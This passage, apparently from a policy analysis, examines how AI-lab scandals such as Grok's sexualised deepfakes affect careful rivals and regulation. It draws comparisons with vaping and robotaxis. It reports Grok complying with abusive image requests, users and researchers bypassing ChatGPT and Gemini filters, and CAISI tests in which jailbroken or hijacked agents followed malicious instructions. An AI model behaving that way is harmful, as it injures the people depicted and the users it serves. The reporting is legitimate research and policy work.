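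That also means there was no unaffected comparison group of Americans, so both studies assume the earlier trend would have continued. This is a real weakness because other events could also have affected sales. News about teenage vaping was already alarming parents, large media companies stopped running e-cigarette advertisements, and in December Congress raised the age for buying tobacco to 21. The sales figures also leave out vape shops and websites. A foundation that takes money from the tobacco company Philip Morris International funded Jin and colleagues' work, although it had no role in the analysis. Wang and colleagues, several of whom worked at the CDC, had no such tie and found the same reversal.

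The rules also changed, mostly for the legal product. Massachusetts temporarily banned the sale of all vaping products in September 2019. *The actual and anticipated effects of restrictions on flavoured electronic nicotine delivery* describes how the ban became a permanent restriction on flavoured vapes that December. Michigan, Washington and Oregon also restricted flavours that autumn. They had drawn up these rules because of teenage vaping, but the lung injuries added to the pressure for them.

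Such rules were expensive for legal manufacturers. In *Evaluation of Statewide Restrictions on Flavored e-Cigarette Sales in the US*, Ali, Vallone and colleagues (2022) compared Massachusetts, New York, Rhode Island and Washington with states that had no restrictions, and found that total sales fell by 25% to 31% relative to those states. This is a better comparison than either of the sales studies had, but it measures the rules' effect and can't show how many would have passed without the outbreak.

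A scandal can help careful firms if it gives lawmakers a specific practice to ban, but the contaminated cartridges were already illegal. Lawmakers who wanted to act quickly could do little more to the people who made them, while they could easily regulate shops and licensed companies. Criminal chatbots pose the same problem. Fraud is already a crime, and the people who sell tools for it on Telegram are hard to find, so a government under pressure to respond may well regulate OpenAI and Google instead.

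The parallel with vaping is weaker for sales. People who gave up vaping were afraid for their own lungs, but a business that uses Claude to write software is in no danger from a criminal chatbot, so it has no obvious reason to cancel its subscription after reading about one.

### A robotaxi accident

The case with the technology most similar to AI had the opposite result. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits, saying that its cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped its driverless service across the country.

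Waymo, Cruise's main competitor and a sister company of Google, kept its permits. State regulators put its request to expand to Los Angeles on hold in February 2024 but approved it within weeks. Waymo was providing about 50,000 paid rides a week by May 2024 and 250,000 by April 2025. General Motors had stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, which removed Waymo's largest American rival.

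The accident did not obviously turn the public against self-driving cars in general. In surveys by the American Automobile Association, 68% of US drivers said early in 2023 that they were afraid of self-driving cars. The figure was 66% in January 2024, three months after the accident, and 61% a year later. However, fear had already jumped from 55% to 68% before the accident, so it may have had little room to rise further.

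No one can say how much of Waymo's growth came from Cruise's failure. Waymo was already expanding, had plenty of money, and by most accounts had better technology. There is no third company of similar size to compare it with. But the case does show that a serious accident at one firm does not necessarily stop a careful rival that sells much the same thing.

The regulator probably made the difference. Each company needed its own permit and had to report its own crashes, so California could punish Cruise without deciding anything about driverless cars in general. Unlike Waymo, Cruise had also misled officials, and in 2024 it admitted to submitting a false report about the accident.

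California later passed a broader law that lets police issue notices to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks traffic rules, and this law also covers Waymo. Waymo has also become the company people most associate with robotaxis. When it recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, Cruise was no longer around to make it look better by comparison.

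### Managing a shared reputation

Firms that fear damage from a rival's scandal can try to improve the whole industry's conduct, or at least its image. The chemical industry did this after 1984, when a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Its main American trade association required members to adopt Responsible Care, a programme with codes of practice on matters such as pollution and emergency planning. In its early years the programme had no outside inspections, and the association did not expel members that ignored the codes.

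King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used government records of toxic releases from more than 3,000 plants to compare members of the chemical industry's self-regulation programme with companies that had not joined. Members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies chose whether to join, and dirtier ones were more likely to do so, so the study can't prove that membership slowed them down, but it gives good reason to doubt that the programme made them cleaner. King and Lenox suggest that a programme without penalties attracts companies that want the reputation without the work.

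The programme may still have protected the industry's reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that accidents at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others, and that this effect weakened after Responsible Care began. Other changes over the same period may explain part of the weakening. But if both studies are right, the programme reduced the harm companies suffered from each other's accidents without improving their conduct. AI labs' voluntary commitments could do the same, unless someone outside the labs checks compliance and can penalise a lab that breaks them.

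Airlines stopped talking about safety in their advertisements. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, traces the habit to the 1930s, when an unwritten rule kept mountains, night flights and maintenance work out of airline advertisements because they might make people think of a crash. Pan Am broke with this in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. In 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. An aviation security expert says in the article that the bombing finally convinced the industry to drop the word "safe".

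Gioino argues that Anthropic should learn from this. Its talk of safety reassures engineers, investors and corporate buyers, but it suggests to everyone else that AI is dangerous, including Anthropic's own. One of its television advertisements showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether AI can be trusted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had thought it was satire. On this view, a lab that advertises how it differs from its rivals causes contagion that partly harms the lab itself.

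The psychology is plausible, but airlines can stay silent about safety because passengers already assume that every airline meets a strict minimum standard. Governments certify aircraft, and investigators publish the causes of crashes. Freedman and colleagues cite earlier research that found little or no effect of a crash on demand for flights, as one would expect if people trust the system more than the brand. AI has no comparable system. If labs stopped discussing safety, customers would find it harder to tell them apart, which would remove the safer firm's advantage in the pricing model.

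Companies that keep safety out of their advertisements can still compete to provide it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid such competition. All three had the technology to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, and they agreed not to compete on it. If AI labs reached a similar agreement about safeguards, none would risk looking worse than the others, and the public would be less safe.

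### Which of these cases AI resembles

Chrysler gained from Toyota's recall because buyers already thought of American and Japanese cars as different. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are all American chatbots that do similar things, so they resemble Toyota, Honda and Nissan more than Toyota and Chrysler. American labs might be in Chrysler's position if the scandal happened at a Chinese lab such as DeepSeek. They could also set themselves apart in some other way. According to the University of Washington's account of the car study, firms should do this before a rival's next recall and keep quiet once it begins.

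Whether a scandal hurts rivals probably depends as much on the type of failure as on the brand. Lead paint hurt toymakers with clean records because it came from a way of making toys that most of them shared. AI labs also train their models in broadly similar ways, so a failure caused by that training could hurt other labs too. Grok's image scandal is more like Cruise's false report to regulators, which gave people little reason to distrust Waymo because it was one company's decision.

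But California could deal with Cruise separately because it already issued permits to each company. Governments without that power over AI labs have to pass a law first, and laws usually apply to every lab.

Toy buyers could buy a book or a video game instead, and many vapers could stop vaping or go back to cigarettes. A company that has built its software around AI has fewer alternatives, so it is more likely to switch suppliers than to give up the technology. That favours careful labs when the scandal is at a mainstream competitor like xAI.

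## How rivals and regulators responded to the Grok image scandal and to criminal chatbots

When Grok undressed people in photographs on request, its main rivals refused similar requests from reporters, which gave them a good opportunity to look safer. The scandal also helped bring those rivals new legal duties. Governments first acted against xAI and X, the social network Musk also owns, but the main investigations moved slowly. Within a year the EU and Britain had passed laws that also apply to other AI companies. Criminal chatbots and altered open models have drawn a narrower response, aimed mostly at the people who make the tools.

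### What Grok did and what xAI changed

Grok is available as a separate app and as an account on X, where it posts its answers publicly. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked it to alter photographs of real people, including children, and it posted the altered images on X.

In the best-known estimate of the scale, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, put the total at about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 showing children. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had made, counted 12,995 as sexualised with the help of an AI tool, and scaled up. The figure for children corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could shift it by a fifth in either direction.

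CCDH did not examine users' prompts, so its total includes both altered photographs of real people and images Grok generated from text alone (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). The New York Times (2026) more cautiously estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days, or about 200,000 a day. It also found that Grok's output in that period exceeded the collections of sexualised deepfakes on other websites.

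xAI tightened its limits in stages. According to Human Rights Watch's *The Human Cost of Unregulated AI Tools* (2026), X promised on 3 January to act against illegal content, but on 9 January it merely restricted the feature to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's spokesperson replied that this turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, told Fortune (2026) that payment details were not a convincing way to identify offenders, since users can easily give false ones, and that the change put no meaningful limit on the model itself. On 14 January X announced restrictions on sexualised images of real people, including a block on users in places where such images are illegal.

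The Reuters tests described earlier came after that announcement. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in the first round and, Malwarebytes reports, with 29 of 43 (67%) in a second round five days later. With so few requests, the fall could be chance. In June, WIRED still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that guides to evading the restrictions were circulating openly. So the difference between Grok and its rivals lasted for months, long enough for customers to notice.

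xAI's management was also easy to blame for that difference. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year. Vergnolle concludes that xAI removed its safeguards or never built them, for speed, edginess and market value. If the public accepts that explanation, the blame should stay with xAI.

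### Whom governments acted against

The main official responses differ in how many companies they cover.

| Measure | Who it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National blocks on Grok, including Malaysia's | xAI | Some lifted after new safeguards |
| Ofcom investigation | X | Open, with no provisional finding |
| European Commission investigation | X | Open |
| EU ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes | All providers without adequate safeguards | In force since 2 December |
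| UK offence of making or supplying nudification tools | Any person or company | Enacted in April, police guidance in October |
| UK power to put new duties on chatbots | Potentially all providers | Ministers have not yet used it |
| UK and US rules on removing intimate images within 48 hours | Online platforms | Enacted |

The fastest measures targeted only Grok. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it in January, and OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) records that some national bans ended after xAI added safety measures. A block like this is about the best regulatory response a careful rival could hope for, because it removes a competitor from the market, at least temporarily, and places no burden on the rival.

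Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, moved quickly at first, contacting X on 5 January and opening a formal investigation a week later. According to Digital Policy Alert, it then announced an audit of X and Grok's behaviour for February and March. But Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in October, when the regulator narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had also examined child protection and found that some accounts with no proof of age could see pornography. That fault had little to do with Grok, and X corrected it. Ofcom had not yet issued even a provisional notice against X.

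The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. X had filed three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". The Commission had not reached a decision by early December, and Vergnolle writes that it was under intense pressure from the US administration to enforce the Act less strictly.

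In the United States, California opened an investigation, and the attorneys general of 35 states demanded that xAI immediately stop producing the images. French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report from March cited by Vergnolle. If they are right, xAI's owner expected to profit from the scandal, and the attention may have offset part of what rivals gained from looking safer than Grok.

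SpaceX, the Musk company that now owns xAI, estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in a filing before its initial public offering, according to Clubic. Other labs can compare that estimate with the cost of safeguards.

### Why Ofcom could not investigate xAI over the images

Ofcom's first obstacle was that British law covered X much better than it covered xAI. The Online Safety Act applies to services where users share content with one another, to search services and to services that publish pornography. In a statement on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said that a chatbot falls outside the Act if people interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search the internet and it cannot generate pornography.

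Grok's images on X came under the Act because other users could see them there. But Ofcom said it could not investigate the separate Grok app for creating illegal images, and was considering only whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks for pornography.

This gap protected every chatbot of the same kind, whatever its maker's record. Parliament could hardly close it for xAI alone, so ministers took a general power. xAI had no British permit that regulators could withdraw, whereas Cruise had one in California. The new power also covered careful labs, partly because nobody had regulated chatbots individually before the scandal.

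A ruling against X could also affect other companies. Vergnolle wants the Commission to establish that a platform's risk reports must cover any chatbot built into its service. That principle would probably apply to Meta, which offers a chatbot inside Facebook and Instagram. It would matter less to Anthropic, which runs no social network. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes a possible fine of up to 6% of X's annual revenue as a warning to AI companies whose image generators can produce the same kind of output.

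### What the new laws require of other labs

The EU ban took effect on 2 December 2026 as an amendment to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, it prohibits putting an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of making child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and using a system for that purpose. It also prohibits putting a system on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent it from making such material.

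The second part extends to labs that had nothing to do with the scandal. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, explains that it covers general image generators and chatbots as well as purpose-built "nudifiers", unless they have adequate technical safeguards. If a general system lacks these safeguards, the ban applies to the part that generates the forbidden images.

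For OpenAI and Google, this is close to the narrow rule in the earlier worked example, which banned something the careful lab already avoided. Both block requests to show a person naked or in a sexual act. Köver gives these blocks as examples of the safeguards the law refers to, but also notes that users can get around them. The burden on a careful lab will depend on how many such failures a regulator tolerates before judging the safeguards inadequate. If it tolerates few, the labs will have to keep finding and fixing weaknesses.

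National authorities will make that decision. In Germany, the authority is the Federal Network Agency, which has received more than 40 new staff positions for its work under the AI Act. If some countries enforced the law strictly and others laxly, it would have less effect on the least careful suppliers, because they can choose where to do business.

The ban was part of a package to simplify the AI Act. The package also gave AI companies a delay they wanted, postponing the rules for AI used in sensitive areas such as employment, education and border control until December 2027. In the European Parliament's statement *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, who co-led the negotiations, described the purpose as legal certainty through longer timelines, along with "an outright ban" on nudification apps. A lab that never made such images could therefore have ended the year with fewer immediate obligations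 in Europe than it had expected. The scandal doesn't explain the postponement, but an assessment of the ban's burden on the industry should also account for the relief from the delay.

Britain's Crime and Policing Act became law in April. Its offences on image generators apply to companies as well as individuals, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, and in October the government published guidance on them for the police, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). The Act also requires companies to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report and prevent people from uploading them again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026), and it exposes technology executives to personal liability. Those duties fall mainly on companies that host other people's pictures, so among AI developers they matter most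 to Meta, Google and X.

The power to extend the Online Safety Act to chatbots is broad. Stephenson Harwood expects ministers to use it through secondary legislation, which receives less parliamentary scrutiny than a new Act. Until they do, a careful lab knows that it will probably face duties but not how much compliance will cost.

### Would these laws have come anyway?

Some of these measures were in progress before the scandal. Ofcom's February statement refers to evidence that a British minister gave to Parliament on 3 December 2025, when the government was already planning to look at how to regulate chatbots. The American 48-hour rule comes from the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. Britain's offence of creating an intimate image without consent took effect in February 2026 but comes from an Act passed in summer 2025.

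Nudifiers had also caused scandals in Europe for years. Köver writes that members of the European Parliament started the campaign for a ban, and that Grok attracted more public attention than any of the small, dubious websites had. The Grok scandal probably made the ban come sooner and made it more popular. We can't tell from one case whether the EU would have acted without the scandal, or how much later.

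The wording of the ban suggests that Grok influenced it. A ban limited to systems built as nudifiers would have missed Grok, which people use for many other things. The clause on missing safeguards covers Grok, and it also covers ChatGPT and Gemini if their filters are too weak. The part of the law that most resembles a response to Grok therefore also applies to its careful rivals. This is an inference from the text, and lawmakers may have had other general-purpose generators in mind.

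The Grok case is unusual, which limits its use as a guide. Grok posted its pictures publicly, its owner is one of the most famous people in the world, and hardly anyone defends child abuse images. Vergnolle considers this the easiest kind of case for a regulator, because the illegality is least in doubt. Governments might respond more slowly, or not at all, if an unrestricted chatbot helped people commit fraud in private. The case can still establish that lawmakers extended the rules to rivals even though those rivals had passed a test that Grok failed.

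### What OpenAI and Google changed

OpenAI and Google had a worse record than the Reuters comparison suggests. Shortly before the scandal broke, WIRED reported that people were using both companies' chatbots to alter images of fully clothed women to show them in bikinis. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) describes a since-deleted Reddit discussion where users exchanged techniques, under a title that called making such images "so easy" with Gemini.

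The two findings are compatible because Reuters made direct requests, which the rivals refused, while the Reddit users shared wordings designed to get past the filters. Having to find the right wording surely deters many people, but it doesn't stop a determined user or reduce the harm to the person in the resulting picture.

OpenAI and Google both made changes after the scandal. CNET's *OpenAI and Google Take Steps to Avoid Abusive AI Imagery* (2026) presents these as an effort "to avoid being the next Grok", but at least one seems to have been an ordinary response to a reported fault. Mindgard, a British company that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, had found a way to make ChatGPT produce intimate images of real people. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) dates the discovery to 1 January, the report to OpenAI to 28 January and publication to 19 February.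 OpenAI corrected the fault. It would have had good reason to do so without the scandal, though the scandal must have made publicity more alarming.

In February 2026, Google introduced an easier way to request the removal of explicit images published without consent from its search results (Wong, 2026, *A simpler way to remove explicit images from Search*). This helps people after someone has made a picture of them, but it doesn't prevent Gemini from making one.

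OpenAI also postponed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT that would have allowed erotic conversations. InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026) dates the decision to early spring, after a meeting of an expert council. The article doesn't link the decision to Grok's "spicy mode", though the timing is consistent with OpenAI wanting to keep its distance from it. If the scandal did influence the decision, it helped delay a product OpenAI had expected to sell.

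The corrections did not last. In June the BBC reported that Mindgard had made ChatGPT produce sexualised and violent pictures of invented adults by slightly changing a widely known prompt. Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* adds that Mindgard had found another way to create nude deepfakes of real people after OpenAI said it had dealt with the first. OpenAI added more safeguards, and the researchers got around those as well.

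In October, a test by The Guardian found that several chatbots refused some requests to remove a woman's dress but took off her hijab when asked, often treating it as a change of style. A woman who wears a hijab may find such a picture as degrading as one that shows her in underwear. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) names OpenAI, Google and xAI as the companies responsible, so Grok did not make its rivals look better on this test. The labs seem to have built their filters around nudity, which the press and the law had concentrated on. A rival's scandal may encourage a lab to fix the fault that was publicised but not a closely related one.

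If rivals gained users from the scandal, the gain was probably hard to see because the companies were already so large. OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week. If a tenth of Grok's estimated 83.5 million monthly users had moved to ChatGPT, its audience would have grown by about 1%, less than it might grow after a popular new feature. People who left Grok because they could no longer make sexual images also had no reason to switch to another chatbot that refused to make them, when nudifiers were the obvious alternative.

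### Whose products do the harm?

Dedicated nudifiers were thriving before the scandal. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted more than 10 million visits to ten of the leading sites in October 2025. No large AI lab sells such a service, so these sites seem to be a clear example of harm from somebody else's product.

But large technology companies that build AI models also help to supply nudify apps. For *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), the Tech Transparency Project set up test accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy and found 135 nudify apps available to him in Apple's and Google's app stores, despite both companies' rules against them. The apps had earned $3.9 billion, though that presumably includes money from people who used them for other things. Indicator found that Meta had run more than 25,000 advertisements for nudifiers in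 2025. So Google's Gemini refused the Reuters reporters' requests while Google's app store offered software that would have fulfilled them, and Meta was in a similar position.

Websites that host open models are also part of this supply. Researchers at AI Forensics tested small applications on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and told WIRED that most could make intimate images without consent and that people were using them to do so. Hugging Face prohibits this, and some pages promoting nudifiers disappeared after WIRED asked about them.

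Fraud is even harder to blame on unrestricted products. Rapid7 and Hughes and colleagues both found that criminals use mainstream AI directly, and the labs' own reports contain similar evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency to cheat young men in Indonesia. Its members typed some requests into ChatGPT themselves and ran an automated chatbot to draw in victims. OpenAI banned the accounts.

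OpenAI can report only the misuse it detects, and nobody publishes an equivalent report on what people do with an altered model on their own computers. The published record may therefore overstate how important mainstream products are to criminals. The bans also show an advantage of these products that a count of abuses would not show. OpenAI could see what the network was doing and cut it off, whereas the maker of an altered model can do neither once someone has downloaded it.

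A ban may not reduce the total harm, though, if the same people switch to an uncensored model. In that case, the ban would make OpenAI's product safer but wouldn't protect the young men in Indonesia. A lab can truthfully say that it removed the criminals it found, but it would need much better evidence to say that most of the harm comes from other companies' products. For fraud, the available evidence tends to suggest the opposite.

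### Rules on tools and on open models

Lawmakers dealing with altered models have mostly held the person who alters them responsible. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), Britain created an offence covering AI models that someone has optimised to make child abuse images, because the models themselves had not been illegal. The offence places no requirements on a lab that releases a general model with ordinary safeguards.

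Similarly, under the EU ban, anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its protections, is liable for the result, which the law treats as a new system. Köver reports that AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, had warned that holding the original developers responsible for every possible misuse would paralyse independent research and leave the market to the few corporations that already dominate it.

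Meta and Google benefit from this choice because many uncensored models derive from Llama and Gemma. A stricter law could have held them responsible for what other people did to their models, or discouraged them from releasing models at all. But enforcement is difficult, because many of the people who alter models are hobbyists and a regulator would have to identify them one at a time.

The websites are also hard for regulators to reach. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of 200 sites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. The search found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. For 22 of the 50, the connection was a page that placed a link to a nudifier beside the politician's portrait or biography. Shultz and colleagues point out that most of the harm occurs on small and often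 offshore sites, while the EU's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms. They want the ban to cover the misuse of open models and the pages that lead people to nudifiers. They would also require app stores, payment companies and web hosts to check whom they serve.

Those proposals would move responsibility from the people who are hardest to find to companies that regulators can easily reach. The same thing happened after the vaping outbreak, when restrictions fell on licensed sellers even though illegal ones had caused most of the injuries. Google would be affected through its app store, regardless of which images Gemini refuses to generate. A lab with no app store, advertising business or hosting service, such as Anthropic, would be affected much less.

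Chatbots sold for fraud have led to less new law in Britain and the EU than nudification tools have. The nudification bans cover sexual images, so they don't apply to a subscription service that writes phishing emails. For now, criminal chatbots have not added to careful labs' burdens or led to a rule that removes a competitor.

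## How labs use the comparison, and whether buyers and the public reward it

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the US government that DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download, took less care than they did. Government testers later found large differences in the same direction. It is less clear whether labs gain customers or trust from such comparisons. Many people tried Anthropic's Claude after an ethical dispute in early 2026, but businesses seem to choose AI mainly for quality and price. Most Americans have no opinion of Anthropic, although it promotes itself heavily on safety.

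### What labs said about DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the ChinaTalk podcast that R1 had done worse than any other model Anthropic had tested at withholding rare information about biological weapons. Amodei didn't think R1 was dangerous in this way yet, but warned that later models could be.

Anthropic and OpenAI both brought up DeepSeek in the advice they submitted that March for the White House's national AI plan. Anthropic wrote that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was clearly malicious. It asked the government to build the capacity to test foreign and American AI models and to tighten limits on AI chip exports. OpenAI called DeepSeek state-controlled and wrote that DeepSeek's models more readily explained how to commit crimes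 such as identity fraud. It suggested that America's closest partners ban Chinese models that endanger users' privacy and security, and separately asked for relief from state AI laws.

A ban on Chinese models would remove competitors without burdening OpenAI. But OpenAI argued for relief from state laws mainly as a way to stay ahead of China, and DeepSeek's poor safeguards played little part in that argument. The government testing Anthropic requested would cover its own models, so the charge that labs want rules to burden their rivals applies less to that request than to the chip controls, which mainly affect Chinese labs.

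### What government tests found

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published its own comparison of three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. The American models responded to 8%. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. In simulations, some sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

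The government presented these results as a reason to buy American AI. In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". That is a reason to be wary of the presentation, but emphasis can't explain a gap between 8% and 94%, and anyone can download DeepSeek's models and repeat the test.

The government has also been slow to publish official results. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months. Meanwhile, labs could make claims about DeepSeek's safeguards that no official figures confirmed or contradicted.

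The tests of Kimi, a series of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, provide less evidence about which developer is more careful. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (December 2025) covered ability, political censorship and downloads, but not whether the model refused harmful requests. British and American testers jointly examined its successor, Kimi K3, in July 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or from carrying out simulated attacks.

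Kimi K3 was also much weaker at cyberattacks than the best American models. In a simulated break-in to a company's network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while they completed 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results don't show how often each model would refuse an ordinary user. But risk depends on a model's ability as well as its safeguards, and an American model could do more damage than Kimi K3 if someone got past its safeguards or stole it.

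Chinese developers also differ from one another. CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026 and found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. But it may resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than the other openly released Chinese models that CAISI had tested (NIST, 2026). A lab that contrasts itself with "Chinese AI" is therefore blaming some companies for others' weaknesses.

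### The Chinese developers' side

DeepSeek has defended its safety record in a scientific journal. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and rated the model much safer when combined with the company's risk-control system, which screens conversations. That system protects only users of DeepSeek's own service, since anyone who downloads the model can run it without the screening.

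Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot's willingness to give up some ability for safety counts against any claim that Chinese labs do not care about misuse.

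But the previous model had scored 33%, so the new one was still far better at hacking. The removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Still, the removal may last longer than a trained refusal, because people who alter open models can strip out a refusal more easily than they can teach a model something it never learned.

American safeguards may have limited Kimi's abilities too. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 might have learned largely from Claude's answers, which would contain little about advanced hacking because Anthropic blocks such requests. This is speculation, but if it's right, Anthropic's safeguards unintentionally made a less careful competitor's product safer.

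Developers kept downloading DeepSeek's models despite the warnings. By NIST's count, downloads from model-sharing sites rose nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and the publication of the test results. The models are free to download, and people who want a free model may care little about a lab's safety comparison.

### The weekend when users left ChatGPT

The best evidence that an ethical contrast can win customers comes from a dispute between two American labs. In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted access to Claude for the US military (*Pathways to AGI*, 2026). Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It lost its Pentagon contract on 27 February, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the next day.

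Users reacted immediately, according to estimates from the analytics company Sensor Tower reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). On the Saturday, American users deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as the day before. Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, and on the Monday they exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose almost ninefold in a day.

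ChatGPT lost much less than these figures suggest. Its daily users in the United States fell by 13% on the Saturday and 5% on the Sunday, but people may use it less on weekends anyway, and the number was only 2% lower than in the previous week. Claude's daily users there grew by 27% over three days. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large, so if that ratio also held for daily users in the United States, Claude could have grown this much by attracting fewer than one in 200 of ChatGPT's users. A small lab can therefore grow a lot from a large competitor's scandal even if the competitor loses only a tiny share of its users.

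Some of the growth may have had other causes. Gemini's US downloads rose 9% at the same time, although Google had no part in the dispute. Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026) reports that Similarweb, another analytics company, put Claude's downloads that week at about 20 times their January level, but cautioned that politics might not be the only reason. Publicity alone must have brought in some people who had never heard of Claude.

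People objected to whom OpenAI was working with and on what terms, not to the safety of ChatGPT, which hadn't changed. President Trump had made the argument more partisan by calling Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). OpenAI is also not an unrestricted competitor. *Pathways to AGI* takes the surge as a sign that Anthropic's mission and its commercial interests may fit together better than critics had assumed. That is plausible when a lab's ethical refusal becomes famous, but a lab can't count on a similar reward for safeguards that nobody sees.

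Claude remained a minority choice among consumers. YouGov (2026) surveyed Americans who had used generative AI in the past 30 days and found that 33.7% preferred ChatGPT, 18.2% Gemini and 6.1% Claude.

### What business customers pay for

Businesses have more reason than consumers to pay for safety. Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic's emphasis on safety assures corporate buyers that its models are less risky, Gioino reports. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and sales figures are only indirect evidence of whether he is right.

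The most detailed public figures come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software. It counts how many of its American business customers pay each AI company.

| Month in 2026 | Share paying Anthropic | Share paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| February | 24.4% | about 35% |
| March | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| May | 41% | 39% |
| July | almost 44% | about 40% |
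| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Both companies' shares jumped by almost seven points between April and May, which may partly reflect a change in Ramp's sample or method.

Anthropic was gaining business customers before the Pentagon dispute peaked. It gained 2.8 points in January, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, and 4.9 in February, almost all of it before the final weekend. In March it gained another 6.3 points, even though the Defense Department had designated it a security risk, as Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* points out. The dispute might have added to the March figure, but growth was already speeding up.

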